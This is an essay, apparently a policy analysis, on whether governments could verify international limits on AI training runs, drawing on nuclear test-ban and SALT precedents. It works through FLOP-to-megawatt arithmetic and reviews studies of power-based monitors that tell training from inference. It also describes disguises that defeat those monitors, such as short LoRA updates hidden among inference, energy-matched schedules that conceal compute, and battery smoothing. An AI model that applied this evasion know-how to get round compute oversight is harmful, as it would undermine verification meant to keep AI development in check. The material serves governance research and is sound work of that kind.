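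Epoch also needed information from inside China, including company disclosures. Its forecast for one unfinished building relies on a report that operators in the area fill about 76% of their racks. Without such reports, the estimate would be much rougher.

### What the chips are doing

Outside observers cannot reliably tell what an AI data center is being used for. They can sometimes tell that it is running, but the same building, chips and rooftop cooling equipment can be used both to train models and to serve users. Epoch AI sometimes cannot establish which company is using a site, because AI developers rent capacity from cloud companies under contracts that are often secret.

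The best public evidence about how a data centre is used tends to come from people. In September 2026 TechNode (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek was building a data centre in Inner Mongolia. People familiar with the plan said that it would hold at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips and that DeepSeek would use them for inference, with no current plans for training. The report thus gives the purpose of the chips as well as their type and number, which Heim and Pilz had said were hard to get from pictures. But the sources were unnamed and described only plans, and overhead images would not show whether DeepSeek later used the chips for training.

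Wasil and colleagues expect that even inspectors inside a data centre would probably need chips that log their own activity to detect a forbidden training run. Power meters beside the chips would give a much finer record than any satellite, but Baker and colleagues list predicting the power use of a given AI workload as an open research problem.

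## Whether a limit on large training runs could be checked from outside

Governments have so far set thresholds for training runs by the number of computing operations. From October 2023 to January 2025, a US executive order required developers to report runs above 10²⁶ FLOP (Rahman and Tajdari, *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, 2026). No foreign government can count a developer's operations from outside. It can best estimate a site's electrical power, so it has to convert operations into megawatts, much as American analysts had to convert the tremor from a Soviet nuclear test into kilotons.

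### From operations to megawatts

The conversion takes two steps:

chips = training compute ÷ (speed per chip × utilisation × duration)

power = chips × power per chip, including cooling

An Nvidia H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, but it spends part of a training run waiting for data. At 40% utilisation, meaning 40% of its top speed, one chip running for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, performs 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ operations, or about 3.1 × 10²¹. Completing a run of 10²⁷ operations (FLOP) in that time therefore takes about 320,000 chips. At 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling and a share of the server's power, they draw about 450 MW.

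A developer that can wait a year needs only a quarter as many chips, and newer chips further reduce the power needed. Epoch AI's figures for Colossus 2, the largest site it lists, imply about 1,180 H100-equivalents per megawatt, not counting power for cooling. The last column uses that rate.

| Training compute (FLOP) | H100s, 90 days | Power, 90 days | Power, one year | Power, one year, newer chips (before cooling) |
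|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁸ | 3.2 million | 4,500 MW | 1,100 MW | 670 MW |
| 10²⁷ | 320,000 | 450 MW | 110 MW | 67 MW |
| 10²⁶ | 32,000 | 45 MW | 11 MW | 6.7 MW |
| 10²⁵ | 3,200 | 4.5 MW | 1.1 MW | 0.7 MW |
| 10²⁴ | 320 | 0.45 MW | 0.11 MW | 0.07 MW |

A 90-day run of 10²⁷ FLOP would need about 270 MW with the newer chips and 670 MW with the Huawei chips at Horinger, which provide about 480 H100-equivalents per megawatt.

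A 90-day run of 10²⁷ FLOP at a single site would take well over twice the average power of the 99 sites in Epoch's database, so analysts would probably know about the site. A 90-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs 45 MW, well above the 10 MW at which Koopmanschap and Barten think most sites become detectable. Spread over a year on newer chips, the same run would need less than 10 MW. The hardware for a year-long run of 10²⁴ FLOP would fit in one of the 12-metre containers Koopmanschap and Barten describe.

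Belfield put GPT-4's training compute at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would take about 6,400 H100s and 9 MW for 90 days, or 1,600 H100s and just over 2 MW for a year. Few developers publish such figures for recent models, but the size of the largest site gives an upper limit for a run in one place. Colossus 2 has the equivalent of about 1.5 million H100s, which could perform about 4.6 × 10²⁷ operations in 90 days, more than 200 times GPT-4's training compute.

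An observer estimating operations from power has to guess several of these numbers. If the observer assumes a 90-day run but the developer took a year, the estimate will be too low by a factor of four. Epoch's usual margin on power is a factor of 1.4, and confusing Huawei's chips with those at Colossus 2 changes the estimate by a factor of 2.5. If all three errors were in the same direction, the result would be off by a factor of about 14.

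A treaty would also have to define what counts as an operation. Nvidia's older A100 chip can do up to 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and 624 trillion on 8-bit ones (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026, *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*). A developer who switched to 8-bit numbers could do twice as many operations in the same time, though each would be less precise.

### The same chips serve users

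Even a perfect estimate of a site's computing capacity shows only how large a training run the site could carry out, and the owner can still say that the chips are serving users. Rahman and Tajdari mention a proposed international agreement that would restrict or prohibit training above certain thresholds but allow inference, so inspectors would have to distinguish training from inference.

Training leaves a pattern in a chip's power use. In each step of a run, the chips compute at high power, then draw less while they exchange results. Unlike inference, training also includes an update to the model's weights, which draws less power because it is limited mostly by the speed of the memory.

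Rahman and Tajdari looked for the pattern in counters built into the chips, which report power, temperature, memory use and other readings once a second. In 1,404 tests on nine types of Nvidia chip, their classifier distinguished training from other workloads with 98.2% accuracy. They then tried to defeat it with 20 families of disguise, such as mixing training with inference or imitating cryptocurrency mining. Against the hardest of these, it caught only 43%. An operator who controls the software could also falsify the readings, so the method needs chips that protect their counters from tampering.

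A probe that belongs to the inspector avoids the second problem. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped one around the power cable of a single Nvidia H200 and sorted five-second recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, using models that were new to the classifier. The weight update was the best clue. The hardest disguise to detect shortened that update by training only a small set of added weights (low-rank adaptation, or LoRA) and surrounded it with inference. Detection fell to between 48% and 88%, but adding a rule that looked for the brief dip in power raised it to at least 98%. The four disguises they tried reduced the operator's training speed by 28% to 69%.

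Both classifiers do worst against disguises their makers did not expect. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, therefore recorded only permitted work and flagged anything that looked different. On one H200, the monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

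The reference recording is the weak point, because inspectors have to make it on the operator's chips. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to a recording of about 28 minutes, the monitor missed one type of hidden training completely. It raised no extra false alarms, and a test with undisguised training would not have exposed the fault. The Americans had wanted trustworthy calibration shots at Semipalatinsk for much the same reason.

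A large site has hundreds of thousands of chips, so nobody is likely to put a probe on each one. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) instead put the meter on the whole site's power supply. All the chips in a training run move through each step together, so their combined demand rises and falls about once a second. This rhythm drifts as equipment warms up or slows down, so the team tracked it with a method used in sonar and the search for gravitational waves. A meter taking at least two readings a second was enough to detect at least 96% of undisguised runs within five minutes, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

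The best disguise in that study was to vary the amount of work in each step. It hid training in up to 73% of five-minute periods, but over a full day the detection method still caught at least 87% of such runs. Irregular steps also make a model learn less efficiently. In a small experiment, the hardest version to detect needed 93% more computation to reach the same result.

These numbers come from simulated data because the team had no measurements from a real site with many chips. Some permitted work has a similar rhythm in its power use and could cause false alarms. An operator could also smooth the demand by putting batteries between the chips and the meter. The operator might have an innocent reason to do this, since grid operators also want smoother demand.

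Detecting a run also reveals little about its size. In their paper on covert compute, Kimpson and colleagues asked how much hidden work a perfect power meter could rule out. The energy an operation takes depends on the number format, the data and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls. The operator can therefore do the declared work with less energy than expected and use the difference for something else. In measurements on A100 chips, a schedule designed to match the expected energy hid work equal to at least 41% of the chips' full capacity.

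An ordinary training run achieves about 40% of full capacity, so the fraction that could be hidden is enough for an entire run. If that fraction held for a site with 320,000 H100s, its operator could hide about 10²⁷ operations in 90 days. Giving inspectors more access, including the ability to re-run the declared work, reduced the fraction to 5.9% in the best case, which would still let the operator hide about 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations.

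### How far away the sensor can be

All of these methods need a device at the site. Putting a meter on another country's power cable is espionage unless the host agrees to it, in which case it is a cooperative measure. Xiao, Feng and colleagues read a chip's electromagnetic emissions from several metres away, even through walls, and worked out the structure of the model it was running. They were studying a way to steal secrets and did not try to distinguish training from inference. At that range, the receiver would have to be well inside the fence of any guarded site.

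One signal, the swing in a data centre's power demand, may travel much further. According to *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026), training can make demand swing by tens of megawatts, and swings at certain frequencies can spread across an entire interconnected grid. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025) simulated this on models of two North American grids and found that larger sites, or sites that were spread out, could make the oscillations stronger.

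Both works are about keeping the grid stable, but in principle a government might also use a sensor hundreds of kilometres away to detect the regular swings in power demand from a training run. The sensor could even be across a border if the two countries share a grid. This would be the closest equivalent in AI to detecting nuclear tests with seismometers. The observer would have to separate one site from every other load on the grid, and a site that ran on its own gas turbines or smoothed its demand might produce no detectable signal.

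For now, the best reply to the objection that a site's size does not show its use is to limit sites instead of training runs. SALT I counted launchers because satellites could not count missiles. A treaty could likewise count every large site as if it were used entirely for training, so that the owner's account of what the chips were doing would no longer matter.

A site limit also restricts services nobody meant to restrict. For example, the data centre that DeepSeek reportedly plans for inference in Inner Mongolia would count in full towards the limit. MIRI's *Summary*, a 2026 article by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes instead that manufacturers design chips that can only do inference. It warns that a determined state might be able to train on the specialised inference chips already on sale, which were not designed to prevent training.

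*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, the longer study by Scher and Thiergart that MIRI summarises, suggests another approach, in which groups of, say, 128 chips would have fast connections among themselves but a link to the outside just good enough for sending text. These groups could serve users well but could not efficiently join a large training run. An inspector could check the cables but a satellite could not, so neither proposal helps a state that has to check from outside.

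### Spreading a run over several sites

A site limit gives developers a reason to split a run among sites that each fall under it. In the simplest version of distributed training, each site trains a copy of the model on different data, and the sites regularly combine their changes. Links between sites are slower than links within one, so researchers look for ways to combine the changes less often without harming the result.

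Scher and Thiergart imagine a training run on 100,000 H100s, split across 20 sites of 5,000 chips each. Each site would need about 6 MW, as much as 5,500 American homes use, and they doubt that this power use would reveal the run. They suppose, for illustration, that splitting the run would cost 30% more, which a government determined to break a treaty could easily afford.

With that penalty, a 90-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take nine such sites, and a year-long run of the same size would take two slightly larger ones. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take 84 sites if it lasted 90 days, or 21 if it lasted a year. The year-long run would need about 100,000 chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think there are roughly ten times as many chips that nobody could trace to an owner.

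The evidence that splitting a run across many sites would work for the largest models is weaker than the arithmetic suggests. Scher and Thiergart rely on small experiments and on Google's training of its Gemini models across several data centres, but those sites are large and connected by Google's own fast network. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues assume that developers can split runs with very little loss, which they describe as deliberately pessimistic. That assumption is sensible for designing inspections, because a scheme that works under it will also work if splitting runs is harder, but it is weaker support for predicting that a government could train a leading model at dozens of hidden sites.

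Splitting a run across secret sites also makes it more likely to be discovered. Dozens of sites would need power connections and many builders, guards and technicians, any of whom might talk. The sites must also keep exchanging data, which a foreign intelligence agency could intercept. A run at two or three sites avoids most of this risk, so verification is hardest for runs near 10²⁶ FLOP and less of a problem for the very largest.

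Lowering the threshold for sites helps only up to a point. A threshold of 5 MW would cover the sites that Scher and Thiergart imagine, but it would also cover many ordinary data centres, and outside observers cannot reliably find sites that small. MIRI warns that monitoring only large sites encourages cheaters to use small ones, and recommends tracking the chips instead. Scher and Thiergart point out that fewer than 20 factories make the relevant advanced chips.

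A limit on a country's total number of AI chips would remove the advantage of splitting them across sites, because 20 sites of 5,000 chips would count the same as one site of 100,000. But another government could check that total from outside only through trade records and rough estimates of factory output. Baker and colleagues treat finding hidden sites and scattered chips as a separate task from checking what known data centres do, and a state would have to do both well.

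### Better algorithms

Limits on computation are meant to restrict what AI models can do, but developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2024 estimate that this efficiency improves about threefold a year. At that rate, a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would have needed about 1,000 two years later. They also cite an estimate that the number of operations chips perform per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year.

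The two trends multiply, so the power needed to reach a fixed level of capability would fall by a factor of 4.8 a year. The next table shows how long that power would take to drop to 10 MW, starting from the 90-day H100 runs above. It also includes a slower and a faster rate of algorithmic progress, because that rate is uncertain.

| Yearly gain from algorithms | From 450 MW (10²⁷ FLOP) to 10 MW | From 45 MW (10²⁶ FLOP) to 10 MW |
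|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3.3 years | 1.3 years |
| 3 times | 2.4 years | 1.0 year |
| 5 times | 1.8 years | 0.7 years |

Even at the slowest of these rates, a barely detectable site could in a little over three years produce a capability that now requires one of the world's larger sites. Both published rates describe the period up to 2024 and may have changed. Scher and Thiergart expect algorithms to improve even faster if AI systems take over much of the research.

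How much this weakens a fixed limit depends on the limit's purpose. The developers with the most chips also benefit from better algorithms, so they are likely to stay ahead. If governments want to slow down the leading developers, a limit on very large runs can keep working for some time. But a limit meant to keep a particular dangerous ability out of everyone's hands has to fall as training a model with that ability takes less computing power.

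A treaty could provide for regular revision of the limit, perhaps by a joint commission like the one the ABM Treaty set up. However, each revision would make checking harder. The Office of Technology Assessment wanted limits on nuclear tests to fall as instruments improved, but a limit on training runs would have to fall as algorithms improved, even if monitoring did not. Within a few revisions, the limit could cover runs too small for any outside observer to notice.

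### Computation after the main run

Developers can also make a model more capable after its main training run. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many tasks, a program or person scores the attempts, and further training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. Inference-time computation gives a finished model longer to work on each answer without changing its weights, for example by having it try several solutions and compare them.

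*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that as these methods improve, rules may no longer be able to rely on the distinction between training and inference. It also raises the question of which operations to count in mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each piece of text.

Reinforcement learning is also difficult for the classifiers. The model spends much of the time generating attempts, which is inference, with weight updates in between. This resembles the disguise Gargiulo and Kulp had the most trouble with, short bursts of training surrounded by inference. An inspector with a probe on the cable might detect the updates but be unable to tell whether they came from a permitted adjustment or a forbidden run.

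A limit could count every operation that changes a model's weights, including those in later training. This would stop a developer from keeping the main run just under the limit and doing the rest of the training as reinforcement learning. But checking the total would require records of the model's whole training history, which only the developer has, and the total would leave out inference-time computation.

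Limiting sites works better against this objection than against the others. The main training run, reinforcement learning and inference all use the same chips, so a site with fewer chips can do less of each. The limit protects less once a model is finished, because its owner can copy it to any machine able to run it. Scher and Thiergart note that small models already run on laptops. If the danger came from a small model, governments would have to monitor far more than data centres.

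### Which limits a state could check for itself

A state can check a limit on the capacity of large sites fairly well if the limit leaves room for error. If the limit is 100 MW, an estimate of 120 MW would prove little, since it could easily be off by 20 MW, but an estimate of 250 MW would be hard to attribute to error. As with the 150-kiloton limit, the parties would need to agree on the margin beforehand. They would also have to define the limit in megawatts to avoid the added uncertainty about which chips are inside.

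Limits on very large runs can be checked only in part. Evidence about a country's computing capacity can show that it was unable to carry out a run, but if it had enough capacity, that evidence can't show whether the run took place. A year-long run of 10²⁸ FLOP needs about 670 MW even with chips as efficient as those at Colossus 2. If a country has much less than that in total, its rivals can be confident that it is keeping to a limit of that size. A country that already has several thousand megawatts for serving users could break the limit without building anything. Epoch put the world's AI chips in January 2026 at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. Together, they could have performed 10²⁷ operations in about two days.

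Outside observation could not detect small training runs. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP spread over a year would occupy about half a percent of Colossus 2, so a government that knew the site's exact size still could not tell whether the run was taking place. A violator training at 10²⁴ FLOP would not need a recognisable data centre.

Harack and colleagues similarly expect a state's own methods to reveal the broad shape of a rival's activities, such as its investment in chips and power, but to be of limited use for checking rules about computations. They judge that such rules for data centres cannot be verified today but could be after about five years of serious effort. One scheme for doing so would put special checking hardware inside each side's data centres and run confidential checks at another centre that both sides had verified.

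## What a quickly agreed AI restriction could cover and what it would leave out

Suppose an AI incident frightened the United States and China into negotiating, and they wanted an agreement within a year. The table sorts seven things they might restrict, roughly from the easiest to check to the hardest. The times in the last column are rough estimates, mainly from Harack and colleagues and from Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. They apply only if the inspected government agrees to the access, and getting that agreement was often the main difficulty in the nuclear cases.

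| Restriction | What outsiders can see | What access would add | How soon that access could exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze or cap on very large data centres | Construction, cooling equipment, approximate power | Number and type of chips | Weeks |
| Declaration of large data centres | Whether declared sites exist; some large omissions | Serial numbers, cabling, sales records | Weeks for the largest sites, years for small ones |
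| Limit on public release of models | The release itself | Tests of a model before release | Simple tests soon; tests that a state could not rig, unclear |
| Ceiling on training compute | Whether a country has enough capacity to break it | What the chips are computing | Inspectors within weeks; a full system in about five years |
| Ban on transferring model weights | Almost nothing, unless someone publishes them | Control over what leaves a data centre | Months at best |
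| Ban on particular research | Publications and hiring | Interviews, auditors inside companies | Months, but never complete |
| Ban on particular internal uses | Almost nothing | Records of what users ask and what models do | Years, and perhaps never at full scale |

A freeze on new data centers would be easier to check than a cap on their size. An observer only has to notice cleared ground or a new row of cooling towers to catch a breach of a freeze, while a cap requires an estimate of megawatts and an agreed margin for error. Both could be checked without the other side's permission, so checking could start on the day of signature. The negotiators would still have to decide whether owners may replace old chips with better ones in existing buildings.

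Declaration is a cooperative measure that satellites can only partly confirm. They can show that a declared site exists and may reveal a large undeclared one. As in Cuba and Syria, a correct count of the declared items would not prove that the list was complete.

A ban on publishing the weights of the most capable models would most closely resemble the 1963 test ban treaty. Every government could detect a breach, because the weights would be openly available. Developers could still train such models and use them internally, much as the treaty allowed underground tests if the debris stayed within the testing country's borders. Detection would help less than it did with atmospheric tests, which a government could stop once caught, because nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded.

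A rule that allowed release only after safety tests would be harder to check. Scher and Thiergart list three difficulties: the testers must know they have the right model, neither side should lose secrets, and the tests must measure what matters. Some chips can already run code in a sealed area that neither party can look into, which helps with the first two. But Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could keep out a well-resourced state, and they say the science of testing models is still in its early stages.

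Photographs cannot reveal private copying of a model, because a model is only a set of files. Inspectors could try to seal a data centre and monitor everything that leaves it, but this would protect only models that had never left. Once copies have spread, Harack and colleagues consider rules on modifying finished models nearly impossible to enforce fully, because modification takes so little computation.

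Rules on internal use are even harder to verify. A computer system's security team and an attacker can use identical wording to ask a model to find the system's weaknesses. A small amount of use might be enough to design a weapon, so inspectors would have to examine a large share of the model's activity, including the private business of companies and armies. Most existing methods of proving that a model ran as declared also take many times longer than running it.

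### A draft treaty with 1972 wording and much lower limits

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, have written out a full treaty. They work at MIRI, and they want to stop anyone from building AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks until someone knows how to do it safely, which they think could take decades. The United States and China would lead the agreement. Its main limits are:

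- a ban on training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP
- a ban on further training of an existing model above 10²³ FLOP
- a requirement that American and Chinese inspectors, present at the site, approve any run above 10²² FLOP
- a requirement that every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents be in a declared facility within 120 days

Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The team chose 16 because that many chips would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP but two years to reach 10²⁴. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded the limit, including the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train.

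Article X of the draft borrows the ABM Treaty's promises on national technical means, including the bans on interference and deliberate concealment. It also defines the term, which the negotiators of 1972 avoided doing, and includes "cyber" capabilities in the definition. Read literally, the ban on interference might prevent a government from keeping out its rival's hackers. The clause protects only methods consistent with international law, so the parties would presumably argue about which intrusions qualified.

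According to the notes to the draft, national technical means would not detect every dangerous violation. An appendix lists satellites as very useful for finding clusters of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more, somewhat useful at 1,000, and no help at 100. The treaty's limit is 16, which is 625 times smaller than the size at which satellites work well. At the 1.4 kilowatts per chip used earlier, 16 H100s need about 22 kilowatts. To find clusters that small, a foreign government would depend on sales records, informants, black market monitoring and, less reliably, inspections.

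The timetable is also inconsistent. The main text gives countries 120 days to declare every cluster above the limit. Under the appendix, they would register clusters of more than 10,000 chips on the first day, more than 1,000 by day 10 and more than 100 by day 100, but would have two years to register the rest. Meeting even the early dates would depend on governments having tracked chips before the treaty took effect.

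Inspectors could demand to see a suspected site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in each country, far more than the seven visits the United States wanted in 1963. However, each of these challenge inspections, which are meant for hidden sites, needs the consensus of an executive council whose first members are the United States and China. As the text stands, either country could therefore block an inspection of itself. Routine monitoring of declared sites would not need the council's consensus.

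The draft also restricts research that would make training much more efficient, allow it to be spread over many sites, or improve AI chips. Scher and colleagues would check compliance through interviews, records of where researchers work, and auditors inside some companies. They think this may be feasible because the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and according to the notes, a new approach to AI might need only a few researchers and ordinary hardware. If researchers stopped publishing, a foreign government would notice, but it wouldn't know whether they had also stopped the research.

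The team says the political will for such a treaty does not exist. Even if it did, two governments could not check compliance with most of the treaty's terms from outside, and they would need far more than a year to build everything the treaty requires.

### Adding hardware or sending inspectors

Harack and colleagues are more optimistic about checking computations, provided that governments install extra equipment. One of their schemes works like this:

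1. Devices on a data centre's network cables record a short code for all the data that passes. The code does not reveal the data, but it can later prove that nobody has changed it.
2. The operator takes the original data, including the training program, to a second data centre that both governments have verified and monitor.
3. Computers there confirm that the data match the codes and test whether the training run kept to the rules.
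4. Only the result leaves the building.

The devices need not be part of the AI chips. A new chip feature would take years to design, manufacture and spread, while separate devices might take as little as several months of focused work. Some recent chips could already produce the codes themselves. The team acknowledges that nobody knows how difficult or expensive the network devices would be at scale. Each government would also have to trust the shared data centre with some of its most valuable secrets.

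Their estimate of about five years starts when governments make a serious effort. If governments began only after a crisis, they could sign a training limit within the year but could not check it properly until several years later. Harack and colleagues also ask how worried a government should be if a perfect verification system covered only 80% of its rival's chips. They give no general answer because it depends on the agreement's purpose. If the agreement capped very large training runs, the remaining 20% might be enough to exceed the cap.

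In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart argue that inspection can often substitute for technology that does not exist yet. Inspectors could immediately visit declared sites, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that nobody removes any. The INF Treaty and the Syrian framework partly support this argument, since inspectors achieved a lot once governments let them in.

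Counting chips does not show what they compute, so inspectors would need much closer access to the work. A government that found network devices too intrusive would be unlikely to prefer foreign engineers in its server rooms. Giving inspectors this access can avoid the engineering delay, but it relies more heavily on the consent that Moscow refused in 1963.

As a fallback, the MIRI draft requires owners to switch off their chips when nobody can verify what the chips are doing. Inspectors would confirm the shutdown, but whether a data centre is idle is also one of the few things about its use that outsiders might partly see, because the fans stop and the roof cools. Two frightened governments could perhaps agree to shut down their largest sites for some weeks and check each other by satellite. Such an agreement is hard to imagine outside an emergency, because it would also stop every permitted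 service running at those sites.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues prefer a permanent organisation that puts continuous monitoring first and inspection second. They found that international inspectorates use remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspect each other. Their proposed network would collect data on electricity grids, chip exports and cloud use, along with readings that operators volunteer. An anomaly could trigger an inspection automatically. They want this because, as they read the record, states tend not to demand an inspection when the suspect has a powerful patron.

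Automatic triggers would remove the veto that weakens the MIRI draft, but every false alarm would then lead to a demand for entry, and AI sites have many innocent reasons to change their power use. The network would also consist largely of cooperative measures, because most of its data would come from the monitored country. It would be no more reliable than the grid operators and cloud companies supplying that data.

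Staffing an inspectorate would also take time. The Uppsala team estimates that nuclear and chemical inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies earn $500,000 to $3 million. The team also expects AI capabilities to change on cycles of 6 to 24 months, so inspectors' procedures would need constant revision. An existing inspectorate made a fast agreement possible in Syria, but there is none for AI.

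### When better monitoring means better spying

Daley argues that better monitoring, which these proposals treat as an aid to agreement, can also make agreement harder. In his modest example, the United States and China must declare any training run above a set size and may carry it out only under monitoring, but neither has to stop developing AI. The agreement is meant to provide warning. He treats crossing the threshold as a sign that something important may be happening, not as a measure of what the model can do.

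A rival could also learn other things from the records. A series of reports on how many chips were busy could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and gaps in the series could reveal how reliable a country's supply of computing is. Combined with satellite pictures and information about hiring and shipments, even a narrow report might help a rival predict when the next model is due. The government that hands over the data also has to consider what future AI systems could extract from it.

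A state that fears spying hands over less information. The other side is then less sure of compliance and asks for more access, while opponents at home cite the uncertainty to demand a stricter standard. Meeting that standard takes more intrusive monitoring, which revives the fear of spying. Coe and Vaynman described the trade-off between transparency and security at a given moment, and Daley adds that progress in AI can keep making it worse.

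His argument is convincing for records that a government has to hand over, which means most of the table from the training ceiling down. It is weaker for a cap on large sites, because satellites can photograph those without the government's consent. A government cannot respond to better satellites by withholding the pictures, but it could still withhold other data, since good pictures make those data more revealing.

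Daley proposes monitoring that can separate information about compliance from everything else and that lets the inspected side check what the other side collected and kept. He calls this "filterability" and admits that nobody knows whether it would work against a state. Harack and colleagues propose a shared data centre with much the same aim.

The two proposals conflict on timing, however. Harack and colleagues note that an inspected government may want checks to come late, when its data are less sensitive. Daley replies, in effect, that a check after a model has been trained and copied gives no warning. A government would have to decide how many weeks of secrecy to give up for earlier warning, and neither proposal specifies the right balance.

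He also wants experts from both sides to test the instruments together before their governments take positions. His precedent is the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing ideas that went into the verification system of the 1996 test ban. AI experts would have to work much faster and start well before a crisis.

### Displacement after 1963 and 1972

Any agreement short of a complete ban leaves some activity open, and people who want to continue can move their effort there, which is called displacement. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of August 1963 left underground nuclear testing legal. After it, the United States carried out roughly 700 more tests, about two-thirds of its total, and the Soviet Union carried out nearly 500. All of these were underground, where the Soviet Union had tested only twice before the treaty.

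Some of this was deliberate. To win over the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Senate, the Kennedy administration promised four safeguards:

- an extensive programme of underground tests
- strong weapons laboratories
- readiness to resume atmospheric tests at short notice
- better means of detecting other countries' tests

The first of these committed the government to displacement before the Senate had voted. A treaty banning all tests took another 33 years.

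SALT I froze launchers but not warheads, and the buildup shifted to putting more warheads on the launchers it limited. By 1975 the United States had Minuteman III missiles in 550 silos. Each missile carried three warheads, but each silo still counted as one launcher. By American estimates, US strategic warheads rose from a little under 6,000 in 1972 to more than 9,000 in 1979, and Soviet warheads rose from about 2,500 to about 5,000.

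These figures show that two agreements which both sides largely kept still allowed nuclear weapons development to continue on a large scale. They do not measure how much of that development the agreements caused. The United States had begun fitting several warheads to its missiles in 1970, before it signed, and the weapons laboratories would have kept testing somewhere without a treaty.

The 1963 ban did much better on fallout. The average worldwide radiation dose from nuclear tests peaked that year at about 0.11 millisieverts and had fallen by more than 90 percent by the end of the century. Part of that drop was due to radioactive decay, but the American, Soviet and British governments also never resumed atmospheric testing, although the earlier moratorium had collapsed within three years. France and China did not sign, and they continued atmospheric tests until 1974 and 1980 respectively.

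The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Limited or Partial Test Ban Treaty (LTBT/PTBT)* (2016) quotes the historian Richard Rhodes, who thinks the treaty did little to limit the superpowers' arms race but helped to slow the spread of nuclear weapons, because underground tests cost much more. It also cites the State Department's view that the treaty had little practical effect on weapons development but set an important precedent.

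### Where AI developers would go

Developers would have an obvious way around each restriction near the top of the table. A cap on large sites, for example, would push them towards smaller sites or countries that had not signed.

A freeze measured in megawatts would repeat the SALT I problem almost exactly, with better chips in place of extra warheads. If computing per watt kept growing by a factor of 1.6 a year, the same buildings could do about ten times as much computing after five years, the length of the SALT I freeze, whereas the number of American warheads less than doubled in seven years. Negotiators could ban upgrades, but each side would then need to know which chips were in the other's buildings, and that takes access or very good trade records.

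After the 1963 test ban pushed nuclear testing underground, hundreds of explosions gave seismologists signals to study, which helped later attempts at verification. If developers responded to a cap on large AI training sites by getting better at training across many small ones, later agreements would be harder to check. Scher and colleagues include distributed training and more efficient chips in the research they would restrict for this reason, but no outside observer could check those restrictions.

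### A first step, or false assurance

One argument for starting with a limited agreement is that very large sites hold most of the computing power. Scher and colleagues expect that registering the biggest clusters first would quickly bring most of the world's AI chips under monitoring, even though most clusters would remain unregistered. An early list would also give later inspectors a baseline. Without one, a government that wanted to verify a stricter limit in five years would have to reconstruct where millions of chips had gone.

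Even the MIRI team, who want the widest ban, propose starting with modest steps. In their scenario, the two governments first issue a joint declaration and promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They then add secure channels, yearly confidential reports on the location and capacity of data centres, and advance notice of major training runs. They negotiate limits and test ways of verifying them only after these steps. The channel that Washington and Beijing announced in September 2026 would belong to the second stage. The team presents this as one possible route and cites the 1963 test ban as a precedent for working within the limits of verification.

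Phasing in restrictions gives states more opportunity to hide chips and set up secret data centres. Waiting also carries a risk that test ban negotiators did not face. If developers produce a model that can do catastrophic harm when someone runs it, limits on training will no longer be enough, and governments will have to control inference, which is the hardest part to verify.

A narrow agreement might also reduce political support for a wider one. The 1963 treaty eased alarm about fallout, which plausibly reduced the pressure on governments to go further, although officials who wanted to keep testing would have resisted a full ban anyway. A leader who has signed a cap on data centres can similarly tell voters that AI is under control, and voters cannot easily see what happens inside the buildings.

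Which side is right depends on which harm the governments feared. Atmospheric tests did their harm through fallout, so a treaty that covered only what outsiders could detect removed most of that harm. A ban on publishing dangerous models could do the same if governments mainly fear that criminals will download them. But the ban would do little to stop a leading developer from building a system that the developer can't control. A cap on large sites would slow that developer until better chips and algorithms compensated for the cap.

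The two cases of displacement also suggest ways to make a narrow agreement less damaging. SALT I's five-year term forced the governments to return to the subject, although slowly. A freeze on data centres would probably need a shorter term because chips improve quickly. After 1974, the exchange of test data had to wait for ratification. To avoid a similar delay, the agreement could require both sides to exchange lists of their large sites and begin joint tests of monitoring equipment when they sign.
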